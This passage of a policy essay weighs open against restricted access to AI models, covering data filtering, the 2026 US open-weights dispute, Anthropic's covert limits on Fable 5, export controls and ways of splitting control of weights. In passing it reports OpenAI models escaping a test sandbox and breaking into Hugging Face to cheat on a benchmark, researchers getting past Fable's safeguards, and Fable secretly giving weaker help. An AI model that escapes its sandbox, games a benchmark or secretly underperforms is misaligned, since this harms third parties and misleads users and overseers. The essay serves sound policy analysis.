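The same formula can also support openness. If each user has a 0.1% chance of noticing a hidden flaw in the model, such as a tendency to deceive, 20 users have a 2% chance of finding it, while 10,000 almost certainly will. However, only the first reported discovery of a flaw helps much, whereas every further disaster does new harm. A small group of experts may also do nearly as well as a crowd. If each of 20 specialists has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

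All these results assume that users succeed or fail independently. Specialists who trained in the same methods may all miss the same flaw, which would make the 88% too high. Would-be attackers may also share an obstacle. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is useless for causing a disaster, and a 10% chance that it gives each user a 1% chance of success. Each user's chance is still 0.1% on average, but the risk from 10,000 users falls from near certainty to 10%. The risk from 20 users hardly changes, at 1.8%.

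Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone, so ordinary users don't have to do it themselves.

The formula gives only the chance of at least one disaster and assumes that all disasters are equally bad. That suits pandemics, where even one would be unacceptable. With fraud or abusive images, the harm comes from large numbers of cases, so the average number of cases is a better measure.

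The added harm also depends on whether people already have the capability. Suppose the 10,000 users already had access to a model that gave each of them a 0.08% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster was then 99.97% before the new release, and the release raises it by only 0.03 percentage points. But the average number of disasters rises from eight to ten. Using the same facts, one analyst could call the marginal risk negligible and another could say that the release increased the harm by a quarter.

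Experience with older models can put an upper limit on guesses about their risk. If a million independent users had run a model without a disaster, the chance of any one user causing one would probably be below three in a million. That record would be weak evidence about the risk from a new model with abilities the old one lacked.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A little retraining can undo safety training, so developers who release open weights may do better to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with certain biology material removed.

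The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored those that appeared harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models on relatively harmless questions that stand in for knowledge useful in biological attacks. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times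 as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards, but it did not weaken the effect of filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for an attacker who can already retrain a model, although they expect suitable training material to be hard to get. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. The study's models were small, and its tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering also seems to work better on precise knowledge than on tendencies such as producing toxic language, so it would probably do little to make the deception experiment's checkpoints safe.

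Moonshot has applied the idea to a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed cyberattack material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

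Even so, the filtered model was better at hacking than its predecessor, so the release gave attackers a more capable model to download. Moonshot aimed to avoid extending the absolute frontier of cyber capability, a much looser limit than avoiding any improvement on earlier open-weight models. Filtering may also work less well for hacking than for biology, because attackers rely heavily on the programming skills that developers want to keep. The two scores do not measure how much hacking ability a determined group could restore by retraining.

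### How open models help defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack, commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, so the company used open models that it could run itself. A company under attack can't wait for somebody to approve its application for access. Advance approval under a programme such as Daybreak might have avoided the refusals, but only for organisations that had already applied.

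Open models also let defenders examine confidential code without sending it to another company, and adapt a model to old software that few outsiders understand. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models increased the coverage of a tool that searches open-source programs for bugs. But closed models help defenders too, as Glasswing's results showed.

Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders can act. Tse and colleagues expect openness to lower the overall risk only if defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers. The NCSC's findings are discouraging, since attackers exploited weaknesses that organisations could have fixed years earlier.

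### The American dispute of summer 2026

Kimi K3's success in July turned this question into a political dispute. News reports on 20 July said the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The administration was divided, since its AI adviser David Sacks publicly supported open models.

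On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter against restrictions. Microsoft organised it (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google, OpenAI and Marin's backer Open Athena.

The joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control them after release and altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in open models. It also warns that relying on a few closed models would leave the country with single points of failure.

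Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants the United States to keep powerful chips out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

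Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while protection against it would take years. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions. Tests can show what a model can do, but much less about what attackers would have used instead or how fast defenders will adapt. If the law required tests and set a pass mark, it would ban the open release of any model that failed, but not open models in general.

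Both Nvidia and Anthropic had money at stake, but commercial interest does not fully predict a company's position. OpenAI sells mostly closed models, yet it signed the letter within days of warning about open ones.

A ban would face legal and practical obstacles too. MINT Research, a news digest written by AI agents, reports that legal experts thought a complete ban nearly impossible because the US constitution's free speech protections may cover downloadable weights. Lambert argued that if only the United States banned a Chinese model, attackers could still get it from China. Later, in October 2026, China proposed draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws.

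### Weights, methods and compute

The summer's dispute was about weights, but a research commons would share chips, methods and data too. The July letter's signatories also asked the government for shared datasets and tools, and for more compute for researchers. A commons could provide any of these without the others.

| What the commons shares | Who could misuse it | Can the commons take it back? |
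|---|---|---|
| Chip time | Users it has admitted | It can stop jobs and close accounts, but cannot recover results that users have copied |
| Methods and code | Mainly groups with the chips and skills to train a large model | No |
| Training data | The same groups, and anyone looking for dangerous documents in it | No, but it can remove those documents first |
| Weights | Anyone who can run the model or pay someone else to host it | No |

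In the formula above, *n* might be a few dozen for the methods behind a very large model, because few groups could afford to use them. For the weights, it could be thousands or millions. Publishing methods mainly adds to Bostrom's worry about a closer race between developers, while publishing weights gives a working model to people who could never have trained it. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

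For the deception experiment, the added risk depends mostly on the starting model. If the group retrains Kimi K3, the capable model is already public, and anyone with enough chips could also train it to deceive. Publishing the checkpoints would save that person the expense, and a fraudster might pass one off as the ordinary Kimi K3. Both dangers are real but probably modest. If a company let the group start from a closed frontier model, publishing the checkpoints would also make that model's abilities public, and the added risk could be far greater.

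In either case, the group could publish its code, measurements and detection methods without the checkpoints. Existing frameworks would give it little help in judging the further risk that a deceptive model might escape its users' control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they find no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

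## What those who controlled access have done with that power

Any arrangement for restricting access relies on whoever controls access to keep to the arrangement's purpose. The record is short, but a company, a government, a nonprofit and an international laboratory have each made contested decisions that outsiders can examine.

### Anthropic and the hidden limits in Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in its most capable class. If a request seemed risky in cybersecurity or biology, or looked like an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Fable itself answered requests for help with building frontier language models, but it gave weaker help than it could have and did not notify the user.

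Anthropic disclosed these safeguards in the model's system card, a 319-page report on its abilities and safety tests. It originally wrote that they "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, change the model's internal activity while it worked, or add a small retrained component. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent no more requests than the average customer, about three in ten of their requests would have received weakened answers.

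Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the passage was on page 13. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement described the other limits but left this one out.

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic explains that it limited this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but it expected some developers to ignore them. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the limit because a hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. It said a visible safeguard takes longer to build well because people can probe it for weaknesses.

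Secrecy was especially damaging to research. A scientist trying to measure how well Fable could do AI engineering might have unknowingly tested the weakened version. If the group planning the deception experiment had asked Fable for code to run training across hundreds of chips, the group might have received poor code and blamed its own instructions.

Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible limits on hacking and biology. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why the company had not treated AI research the same way, and called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard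 of the nonprofit Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed that the leading laboratory agree not to use its top model for such work, and that everyone else have access to it. Howard's rule would hold back the leader, but it would also help any careless developer catch up, which Anthropic said it feared.

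These critics had nobody to appeal to. But Anthropic had competitors, and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, so it had reasons to protect its reputation. Late on 10 June it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Opus 4.8 would now answer the flagged requests, and users would see a notice every time. Developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after the change.

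In September 2026 Anthropic still listed frontier model development among the reasons Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could block a request, and it charged customers for blocked requests even when the block came before any answer. This restriction targets work that Marin and similar projects do every day, such as building the systems that train a model on many machines. These projects can now see when a request is blocked and turn to another model.

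Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the policy and quickly dropping the secrecy. But it also chose the remedy, so the reversal did not address Konwinski's complaint that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

### The American government and the June export controls

On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the order was a licence requirement that covered every destination and every foreign person. National Law Review calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

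Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

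Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. The models tested included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which Commerce's order did not cover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the reported technique added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 54 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter two days after the order. They also asked for an open, scientific process in future.

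A legal technology start-up, Legion, sued the government, but the ban ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside them, and a large amount of compute. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Congress had never passed a law requiring government approval of a model. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, nonetheless wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

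Personal relations may have mattered. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites reports that officials found Dario Amodei too difficult to talk to and that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown replaced him in White House meetings. President Trump said he had considered Anthropic a security threat until he spoke to Amodei at a summit. A university group could not have offered the government compute or met the president.

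The government still had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had warned that models of this class could help attackers, and officials who hear that somebody has got past the safeguards may not have weeks to investigate. A successful attack, unlike a mistaken ban, can't be reversed. Anthropic also agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in law. The order's breadth is harder to defend because it cut off defenders along with possible attackers. The National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos during the dispute. Commerce lifted the controls only for these two models, so it could issue a similar order against any other model.

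### Approving GPT-5.6 customer by customer

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to do this before a launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told staff in a memo quoted by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

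OpenAI sent officials a list of names and received feedback, but its executives could not share how the officials decided, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a WIRED article. A company missing from the final list might not know whether OpenAI had not proposed it or the government had rejected it. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which companies would show new models to the government before release, and the order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. But the process did not exist yet, and the government had just forced the best models of OpenAI's main competitor offline, so OpenAI's consent was only partly voluntary.

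OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that officials who have no published criteria and hear no appeals could favour some companies over others. There is no public evidence that they did so here. Hashim also criticises the lack of standards, but thinks it is good that the government acted at all.

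The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more testing, and the models became generally available on 9 July, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. The 13-day delay was a small burden for a safety measure, since it gave the government time to test a model with strong hacking skills. But it also served as a way to choose customers, and rejected companies had nothing they could contest.

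### OpenAI and its founding promise

OpenAI changed its policy on access over several years, and the first reinterpretation took place in private. When its founders announced the nonprofit in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI made a weaker legal commitment to seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

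Three weeks after the announcement, somebody sent Musk the Slate Star Codex essay against open AI, and Sutskever responded with the email about becoming less open. He told his co-founders that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI first published the exchange in March 2024, in response to a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its mission.

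Other emails from the litigation show that the founders did not entirely trust one another with control. In September 2017, during talks about a for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over a future AI. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in 2018.

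OpenAI's public commitments then weakened. In its tax filing for 2016, it said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, but it dropped that statement from its filing for 2018. In 2019 it set up a company, under the nonprofit's control, that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in. In 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, training data or methods, citing both competition and safety.

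OpenAI had good reasons for some of this. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but the nonprofit received only about $135 million in donations, not much more than the rough estimate given earlier for GPT-5's final training run alone. The arguments Alexander and Bostrom made for caution near the end of a race also apply to OpenAI more than to most developers. OpenAI also published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, so it has not closed everything. But closing its research served its commercial interests as well as its stated concern for safety, and outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced the decision.

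The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the formal power to correct the company. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute showed that a board with the legal power to act can still lose if the staff can leave for another employer, though it was not about open research.

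In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. Under the structure completed that October, the nonprofit appoints the company's board and initially held about 26% of its shares. None of this restored OpenAI's promise to publish its research. The attorneys general could defend the nonprofit's purpose of benefiting humanity, but that purpose is broad enough to justify publishing everything or almost nothing.

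### CERN and Russia

CERN's members changed their access policy openly and by vote. In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new collaborations with Russian institutions. In June it announced that it intended to end its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024, and it confirmed this in December 2023. The agreement with Russia ended on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutions lost access to the laboratory.

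Observers have no vote on the council, so Russia could only protest. Some physicists in member countries also objected, pointing out that CERN had worked with Soviet scientists throughout the Cold War, even after the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and that it existed partly so that scientists from hostile countries could keep talking to each other. The council drew the opposite conclusion from the same ideal. It argued that CERN had always promoted peace through cooperation across borders, and that one country's aggression against another violated the values behind that cooperation. CERN's founding convention does not settle which reading is right.

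The council limited the damage in several ways. It gave experiments more than two years to take over work from Russian teams. CERN decided who could stay by employer, not nationality, so a Russian physicist with a post at a French university could remain. By contrast, a French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic lost access to Fable overnight because of their nationality. The council also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow, although many Ukrainians wanted that to end too. Russian scientists could still read CERN's papers and download its public data.

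### What the cases have in common

| Case | Notice | Who could press for a change | Correction | What the key holder kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden limit | A passage in the system card | Customers and researchers, through public criticism | Visible after about a day | The limit |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Anthropic, through negotiation; courts | Lifted after 18 days | The power to restrict other models |
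| GPT-5.6 approvals | None for customers | OpenAI, through talks with officials | General release after 13 days | The option of asking again |
| OpenAI's founding promise | Founders agreed on a new meaning in private | The board, state attorneys general, courts | Plan to end nonprofit control dropped after five months; openness not restored | The choice of what to publish |
| CERN and Russia | More than two years | Member states, by vote | None | The ban |

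In each case the key holder could connect its decision to a purpose it had already stated, whether safety, national security, benefit to humanity or peaceful cooperation. It rarely had to break a clear rule, because it interpreted the purpose itself. A promise to control access for the sake of safety therefore gives outsiders little protection unless it is specific enough for others to judge whether the holder has kept it.

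The people who lost access rarely had a formal way to object. Change came when someone with independent power intervened: well-known researchers whose opinion Anthropic valued, a company with technology the government wanted, or state officials with authority over charities. A doctoral student in Brazil has none of these advantages. Competition probably helped in the Fable case, since dissatisfied customers could go to OpenAI or Google, but researchers who depended on a single world project would have no alternative.

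One key holder can also override another. Anthropic had carefully chosen its Glasswing partners, but the June order cut off their access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else's. An American research commons that hosted a powerful model could receive a similar order. Scientists who had already downloaded Kimi K2.7 didn't face this risk, because no government could switch off their copies, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

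We cannot tell from these five decisions which type of key holder is most reliable. They are known because they caused disputes, and nobody has counted the ordinary decisions that went well. Over a thousand independent decisions, a key holder that decides badly once in a thousand times has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and one that decides badly once in ten times is practically certain to have one. A single known failure is therefore only weak evidence of how reliable a holder is. The stakes also differed, since CERN controlled particle accelerators and the others controlled AI models.

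Uneven disclosure also distorts the record. Critics learned of Fable's hidden limit because Anthropic documented it, and of OpenAI's private reinterpretation because a lawsuit made the emails public. A more secretive key holder could behave worse and appear to have a cleaner record. User-governed infrastructures have had no comparable scandal, but none has yet controlled a frontier model that a government or rival badly wanted to restrict.

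## Ways to divide control of access among several parties

In June 2026, Anthropic could hide a limit from its customers and the Commerce Department could cut those customers off, each without anyone else's agreement. A commons could keep some material restricted without giving any one body that much power. It could assign different decisions to different bodies, bind gatekeepers to rules that outsiders enforce, set dates for opening access, or design the technology so that no party can act alone.

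### Owners who do not choose the users

NASA owns the Hubble Space Telescope but doesn't pick its targets. Astronomers apply to an institute run by a consortium of universities, outside astronomers rank the proposals, and the institute's director grants the time. Since 2018 the reviewers have not seen the applicants' names. The owner of a computing cluster could give up allocation in much the same way:

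1. The owner promises a fixed number of chip hours a year and keeps the machines running.
2. Researchers apply to a separate allocation body.
3. Reviewers with no ties to the owner or the applicant score each proposal.
4. The owner runs the winning jobs and may refuse one only on published technical or legal grounds.
5. The allocation body publishes each refusal without the applicant's name, giving the reason and how long the decision took.

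These rules would stop a donor from judging research on its own products, as a company on the NAIRR pilot's matching committee can. Donors will still want seats on the allocation body, so it needs to cap their votes. If the Genesis Mission's donors had votes in proportion to their donations, Nvidia would have about 42% and AMD 21%, and the two chipmakers could outvote everyone else. A charter might limit each donor to 5% of the votes and all donors together to 25%, though a disappointed donor could still leave.

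Publishing refusals of access would let outsiders check whether newcomers or a donor's critics are turned down unusually often. The NAIRR pilot's published totals don't allow this check.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar separation for closed models. A company would give universities or nonprofits access codes for its model. Each partner would approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse, which the company could trace through the codes. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's user data. Because a company could leave its critics off the list of partners, Longpre and colleagues want the NAIRR to help choose them.

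Peer reviewers can judge which projects deserve scarce chips, but they may know little about which results are safe to publish. A commons that relied only on peer review would still need someone to decide what to release.

### Rules for refusing researchers

Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal after several companies suspended accounts used for public-interest research. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

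They ask companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its released models in good faith, even if they provoke output that its terms forbid. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to penalise their accounts. The procedure would work like this:

1. The company publishes its criteria for research access and answers each applicant by a deadline, with reasons.
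2. Researchers test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users and promptly report what they find.
3. They keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company can fix it.
4. A researcher whose account the company suspends can appeal, ideally to independent reviewers, and gets the account back if the work was in good faith.

The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. It also could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

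More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting such protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Organisations that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action, waive some of their terms, and support researchers sued by third parties. These promises cover only systems that the organisation owns or controls, and they address lawsuits more than account closures.

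A company's promise also cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but CyberScoop reports that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A safe harbour mainly protects people who can already use a model, and does not oblige a company to let anyone retrain one. The 90-day delay suits flaws that a company can repair on its own servers, but a flaw in published weights remains in every copy.

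Appeals can also weaken safety if only rejected applicants may bring them. Suppose that 90 of 100 proposals are harmless and 10 are dangerous, and that a panel misjudges a tenth of each kind. It refuses nine harmless projects and approves one dangerous project. If all 18 rejected applicants appeal to a second panel with the same error rate but independent errors, the number of harmless projects refused falls from nine to about one, but the number of dangerous projects approved rises from one to about two. A commons could correct this by letting a safety reviewer appeal against approvals.

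### Opening on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute's proposed trade addresses a different problem. American companies release open-weight models irregularly, so nobody can plan around the next one. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear rivals will copy them through distillation. Under the trade, they would have to publish, on a predictable schedule, models that pass an independent evaluation to get the antitrust protection they want from Congress for cooperating on security. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and suggests they may have avoided unreleased ones for fear of regulators.

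The institute admits that the suitable range is narrow, because a model must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe to publish, and no threat to companies' intellectual property. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, which shows how narrow the range is. If a company published each model a year after launch, stronger open-weight models would usually be available already, so the release would add little risk but also little value. Publishing after two months could add a lot of both. Choosing a release date therefore does not remove the need to judge whether a model is safe.

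That judgement needs an evaluator, but the American government's new voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If a laboratory kept its antitrust protection whenever a model failed, it could protect its sales by submitting models that were likely to fail. Removing the protection after a failure would put pressure on the evaluators to pass a dangerous model, and a mistaken pass would be permanent.

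The AI company Thinking Machines prefers to open its models in stages, without a fixed date. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes early access for defenders, retraining on the company's servers, access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers, and monitored access for the public. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported doing so. Before publishing its Inkling models, it retrained copies to comply with harmful requests, to check whether removing the safeguards revealed new dangers. It also gave four outside organisations early access for testing. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

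*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends tiers of release based on demonstrated safety. Tiers let a company stop when it finds a danger, but also when it would earn more by keeping the weights. A commons could combine the two approaches by scheduling the decision rather than the release. On a fixed date, outside evaluators would have to publish a pass or a refusal with reasons, and a refused model would automatically be reviewed again six months later.

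### Splitting a secret among several holders

Under all these rules, someone with a copy of the weights could still ignore the decision and publish them. Cryptography can make that harder. The operators of a commons could encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among three bodies, so that any two could unlock the weights together but none could do so alone.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret among several parties. A toy version uses the secret 7 and arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

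1. A computer picks a random number, here 3, and forms the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0.
2. It gives the three holders the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. These are 10, 13 and 16, which become 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11. It then deletes the secret and the line.
3. Any two holders can reconstruct the line. The first two subtract their shares to get 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from the first share gives 10 − 3 = 7.
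4. One holder alone learns nothing. Someone who knows only that *f*(1) = 10 can draw a line to every possible secret from 0 to 10, and all 11 are equally likely.

Real systems use far larger numbers. Porechna (2026) explains in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* that companies that store digital assets already rely on approval by a set number of parties.

The number of holders who must agree affects both the risk of a dangerous release and the risk of blocking a justified one. Suppose the holders act independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing to a dangerous release and a 10% chance of refusing or being unavailable when a release is justified. Both figures are invented.

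| Who must agree | Chance of a wrongful release | Chance of blocking a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

A two-of-three rule does better than a single holder on both counts. This advantage shrinks if one government can pressure two of the holders, or one donor funds them both, so a commons should choose holders in different countries with different funders.

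Splitting a decryption key among several holders stops protecting a model once anyone has a full, unencrypted copy of its weights. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a person who copies them at that moment no longer needs the key holders. Splitting the key also does not secure copies that the developer kept from training. A commons would have to encrypt each checkpoint as soon as its machines created it and never let users download one.

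Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a model without any party seeing all of it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term shared model governance for arrangements that require every party's agreement to train or run a model. One method, homomorphic encryption, calculates on numbers that stay encrypted. In another, secure multiparty computation, each party calculates on its own shares. *CryptGPU* (2021) applied two-of-three sharing to neural networks on graphics chips. It assumes that all three parties follow the procedure and do not pool what they see.

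*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic et al., 2018) argues that homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation both require far too much computation for training large networks. It proposes giving each party a different part of the model's weights, which adds little computation but lacks the mathematical guarantees of encryption.

Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip, are a more practical option for models that already exist. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* explains that several parties can agree on a program, send their encrypted inputs to an enclave, and let only the intended person read the result. *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance*, from the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security, describes a proof of concept for lending a model to someone who runs it on their own machines but cannot read its weights.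 But the parties have to trust the chip's maker, and a flaw in the chip could expose the whole model.

### Project Tapestry

Several institutions can also share control from the start by training a model together. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, is trying this in Project Tapestry, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. Its founders want countries and institutions to help shape a large model without handing over their data. Each round of training works in four steps:

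1. Every partner starts from the same base model.
2. Each partner trains its copy on its own machines, with data that may be confidential or unable to leave the country by law.
3. The partners send their updated weights, and none of that data, to a central project, which merges them. In the simplest method, a weight that is 0.4 at one site and 0.6 at another becomes 0.5.
4. The partners get the improved model back and may build their own versions, which they fully own.

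The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports the first result, from 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. A site that lost its connection kept training locally. But merging the weights half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing power than the Australian one, finished early and absorbed only a couple of its partner's updates. Training on culturally specific text changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

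The project planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It will not attempt anything near the frontier before summer 2027, and then only if it has enough computing power, data and money.

Data kept locally can still leak, because a model can memorise its training text. Dean Wampler of IBM, who leads the engineering, acknowledged this in the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*. The AI Alliance has provisional working groups on such leaks and on preventing one member from taking over the project.

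Tapestry protects partners from a central body that refuses them access, but it does not divide control over release. Each partner has a full copy and could leak or misuse it, so the arrangement resembles the "any one of three" row in the table. If each of 30 partners had the same 5% chance of wrongful release, the chance of at least one would be 79%.

### Models that no participant holds in full

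The research company Pluralis is trying to train large models without giving any participant a full copy, partly for commercial reasons. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes that people who contribute computing power receive the right to use the finished model in proportion to their contribution. That right would be worth little if anyone could take a copy of the weights.

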